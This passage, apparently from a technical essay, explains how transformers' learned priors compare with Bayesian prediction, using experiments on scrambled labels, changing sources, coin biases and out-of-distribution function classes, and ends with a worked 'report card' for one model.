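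$$I(\varepsilon) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P\big(\text{test error of } f \le \varepsilon\big)} .$$

If one candidate in eight generalises well enough, singling out the good ones takes three bits. An earlier paper by the same group, *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), used the share of generalising functions among those that fit the training data. The 2024 definition makes the distribution over candidates explicit, and the choice of distribution can change the number of bits a great deal.

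Suppose that "copy the first bit" is the true rule in the five-bit task, and the examples cover all 16 inputs on which it agrees with the original majority vote. The information needed to get every disputed query right is:

| Distribution over functions that fit the examples | Information needed |
|---|---|
| all 65,536 functions equally likely | 16 bits |
| half the original prior on copying any one bit, half on a majority of any three | 1.58 bits |
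| half on copying the first bit, half on the original majority | 1 bit |

Allowing two mistakes on the 16 disputed inputs would reduce the first figure to 8.9 bits, since 137 functions would then be good enough. The measure is lower when the distribution puts more weight on functions that generalise, even if they are not exactly right. If we use a model's own implicit posterior as the distribution, the measure is also related to log loss. For a model that gives template $A$ a weight of 0.9375, it is 0.09 bits if only $A$ generalises and 4 bits if only $B$ does.

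Boopathy and colleagues applied the definition to ordinary training on images. They estimated that recognising handwritten digits required 2,568 bits of bias if the candidates came from a broad class of smooth functions, but 38 bits if they came from trained neural networks. For a standard set of colour photographs, the figures were 2,670 and 327 bits. Choosing neural networks therefore supplied much of the necessary bias on these tasks.

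The exact sizes are uncertain because a probability of $2^{-2568}$ is too small to observe. Boopathy and colleagues sampled candidate functions, fitted a curve to their test errors and used the curve's tail to estimate how rare good functions were. They derived an error bound for this method, but the bound depends on how well the curve describes the true distribution. For a small transformer with a known list of templates, an experimenter can often count the functions instead.

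### Scrambled labels

Feder and Urbanke's scrambled-label test shows how much a learned preference can hurt predictions when the source changes. Their transformer kept treating each label as a pair of separate values, although the scrambling had made those values depend on each other.

They calculated the loss that would remain for the Bayesian reference even after an infinitely long sequence. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the current values in a pair and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the next ones, this loss is

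$$\big[H(b_1 \mid a_1) + H(b_2 \mid a_2)\big] - H(b_1, b_2 \mid a_1, a_2),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. The first two terms give the uncertainty when a predictor treats the values separately, and the last gives the uncertainty when it uses their connection.

For example, suppose a source produces only the pairs (0,0) and (1,0), each with probability 1/2 regardless of what came before. The next pair has 1 bit of uncertainty. If we exchange the labels for (1,0) and (1,1), the pairs become (0,0) and (1,1). Each value now looks like a separate fair coin, so a predictor that treats the two values separately needs 2 bits per pair. The source is as predictable as before, but this predictor uses one more bit per pair than necessary and can't learn to avoid it.

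In the harder of Feder and Urbanke's two settings, the formula predicted that the extra loss would approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's measured extra loss was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian reference's was 2.299, so most of the transformer's difference from the prediction comes from the finite length of the sequences. In the easier setting, the predicted limit was 0.966 bits, and the transformer had reached 1.040 and the reference 1.039.

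In the harder setting, a predictor that knew the source would lose about 3.1 bits per token, and guessing evenly among the 64 labels would lose 6. The transformer lost about 5.4, so it achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Adding layers did not close the gap. Two four-layer transformers followed the reference more closely early in the sequence, but their extra losses after 1,024 tokens were still 2.300 and 2.305 bits.

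The same preference is very useful on ordinary labels. Two separate chains with eight values each have 112 free probabilities, whereas a general chain over 64 labels has 4,032, so a predictor that treats the values separately can learn from far fewer tokens. After 1,024 ordinary tokens, the transformer's loss was only 0.066 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source.

### A source that changes midway

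Preferring sources that stay the same similarly increases the loss when a source changes. When Feder and Urbanke replaced one chain after 256 tokens, the transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 0.239 bits instead of 0.066, and when they replaced both, it was 0.416. The Bayesian reference had almost the same extra loss, at 0.236 and 0.417 bits. It is designed for chains that never change, so it keeps combining the 256 obsolete tokens with the newer ones.

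They also tested their two coin transformers, one trained only on the 20% and 80% coins and the other on every possible bias. The table gives their extra loss on the next toss after 256 tosses, with the Bayesian value in brackets:

| Test coin | Trained on 20% and 80% | Trained on every bias |
|---|---|---|
| always 40% heads | 0.130 bits (0.151) | 0.003 bits (0.003) |
| 20% heads, then 80% after 64 tosses | 0.001 bits (0.000) | 0.080 bits (0.081) |
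| 20% heads, then 80% after 128 tosses | 0.598 bits (0.569) | 0.276 bits (0.280) |

The narrow prior helps greatly when the coin changes early, because the newer tosses soon outweigh the old ones and the 80% coin is one of its two candidates. The broad prior leads to a prediction of about 65%, the overall frequency of heads. When the coin changes halfway, the old and new tosses balance each other on average. The narrow predictor then often assigns high probability to the wrong coin, while the broad one predicts about 50%, which gives a lower loss.

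The narrow predictor's candidates don't include the 40% coin, so the Bayesian reference settles on the 20% coin instead. The transformer did slightly better on the 40% coin by departing from the reference, but slightly worse after the late change. Departing from Bayes can therefore help or hurt when the prior is wrong.

### Prompts that training leaves undetermined

In *A Research Question*, an undated note, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár asks what we should expect a transformer to do in such cases. In his example, a network trains on sequences of two symbols, one of which makes up either a third or two thirds of each sequence on average. The test sequences contain both symbols equally often.

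A predictor that gave both training sources equal weight would predict these sequences as well as possible, since the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2. A Bayesian predictor usually puts nearly all its weight on one source, because each extra occurrence of a symbol doubles the odds for the source that favours it, and in a long random sequence the two symbols' counts typically differ by many occurrences. Its loss is then 0.085 bits per token higher than with equal weights.

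The network doesn't have to copy this behaviour, because long balanced sequences hardly ever appear in training. A particular sequence with 50 of each symbol is 361 times less probable under the training mixture than under the balanced source, and one with 500 of each is about $4 \times 10^{25}$ times less probable. Even a billion training sequences of that length would almost certainly include no balanced one. Networks with almost the same training loss could therefore continue such a sequence very differently, and Huszár leaves open whether they would do better or worse than Bayes.

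When a prompt has probability exactly zero under the training distribution, neither the training loss nor Bayes' rule determines an answer. For example, the pairs 3→8 and 10→8 can't both come from a one-to-one mapping, so neither template in the shift experiment allows a prompt containing both. The network will still output probabilities, but they depend on how its architecture and training extend what it learned from other prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to call its answer a departure from Bayes' rule.

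### New functions and old candidates

The posterior predictive can approximate a function that never appeared in training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a transformer only on functions with one sudden step, and it produced smooth predictions. Suppose three functions, which step from 0 to 1 at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, fit the examples equally well. Their average rises from 0 to 1/3, then to 2/3, then to 1. With many possible step locations, the average becomes almost a smooth ramp. The transformer's predictions closely matched this average, so their smoothness isn't evidence that it preferred smooth functions to steps.

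This helps when the true function is a gradual rise, but it can fail on other shapes. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter also allowed downward steps and tested the network on data that rose and then fell. The average of one upward and one downward step could fit these data exactly. But each step alone fits part of the data very badly, so the posterior gives both little weight and produces a much flatter prediction, which more data would not fix.

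Researchers disagree about how far transformers can go beyond the functions they were trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni are sceptical in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025) that the earlier paper found that transformers trained on several classes of function come close to the best choice when the test function belongs to one of those classes, but struggle when the functions or inputs shift.

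Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, all with 20 inputs. When tested on a class it hadn't been trained on, each transformer had about the same error as a model from its training class fitted to the prompt's examples. The transformer trained on linear functions also had the sharp rise in error at 20 examples that is typical of linear regression on data it can't fit.

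A transformer trained on all three classes did about as well on new kinds of function as whichever single-class transformer did best. The broader mixture therefore gave it more candidate functions, but no clear ability to go beyond them. This evidence comes mostly from comparing error curves, and two predictors can have the same error while giving different answers. Comparing the predictions of the transformers and the fitted models on the same inputs would show more directly whether they followed the same functions.

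Müller, Hollmann and Hutter challenge the sceptical view with a transformer trained on straight lines and on waves without a slope. Given a prompt from a slightly sloped wave, the transformer predicted a sloped wave, although no training function had that shape. The exact posterior predictive was also a sloped wave, because averaging a line and a wave produces one.

By contrast, one of Wang's tests used sums of linear and quadratic functions, and the transformer trained on all three classes did at best about as well as the best transformer trained on a single class. The difference may be due to the amount of evidence. The sloped waves were noisy and their slopes slight, so both lines and waves could keep some weight. If the examples clearly favour one class, Bayes' rule gives that class nearly all the weight, and the prediction no longer combines classes.

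Further data on the sloped wave support this explanation. As examples accumulated, the exact posterior predictive moved to a wrong answer, much as it does for a coin whose true bias is missing from the prior. The transformer kept predicting a sloped wave, so it described the data better than the exact posterior predictive did, although this made it a worse approximation to Bayes. This one example doesn't show that transformers generally depart from Bayes in useful ways.

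Wang and colleagues also found a preference that hurt a language model's answers. They gave Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, examples in which the correct answer was spelled backwards. When the right output was a country's capital in reverse, for instance, the model more often reversed the country's name. They suggest that reversing a given word is more common in training text than finding an answer and then reversing it. Preferring the more common task would normally be sensible, but here it conflicted with every example in the prompt.

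### A report card for one model

There are enough results on Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformer for pairs of values to evaluate it fully. Each loss is the excess, in bits per token, over the loss of a predictor that is given the source, measured after 1,024 tokens in the harder setting.

| Question | Transformer | Bayesian reference |
|---|---|---|
| Which structure does it prefer? | two separate, unchanging chains | the same, by construction |
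| How closely does it agree with Bayes? | KL divergence below 0.005 bits in all four tests | not applicable |
| Extra loss on expected sequences | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| Extra loss after one chain changes | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Extra loss after both chains change | 0.416 | 0.417 |
| Extra loss with scrambled labels | 2.309 | 2.299 |

The scrambled sequences are a control for the first entry. They fit a general chain over 64 labels but not two separate chains, yet the transformer still predicted as if the values were separate. It had never trained on general chains, so its "preference" may only mean that it never learned to use them.

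The second entry holds only for long sequences. On ordinary labels, the transformer's largest gap to Bayes at any tested length was 0.124 bits, but after 32 scrambled tokens, its loss was 0.209 bits higher than the reference's. Someone planning to use short prompts would need a separate report card for those lengths. The figures also come from one training run, so they don't show how much another two-layer transformer would differ.

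To turn the losses into a judgement, we need to estimate how often each kind of sequence will occur. If 90% have ordinary labels and 10% have scrambled ones, the transformer's average extra loss is

$$0.9 \times 0.066 + 0.1 \times 2.309 = 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

and the scrambled sequences account for about 80% of it. Suppose an alternative predictor ignored the pairs and lost an extra 1 bit on both kinds of sequence. The transformer would still be the better choice in this case, but the alternative would overtake it once more than 42% of the sequences had scrambled labels.
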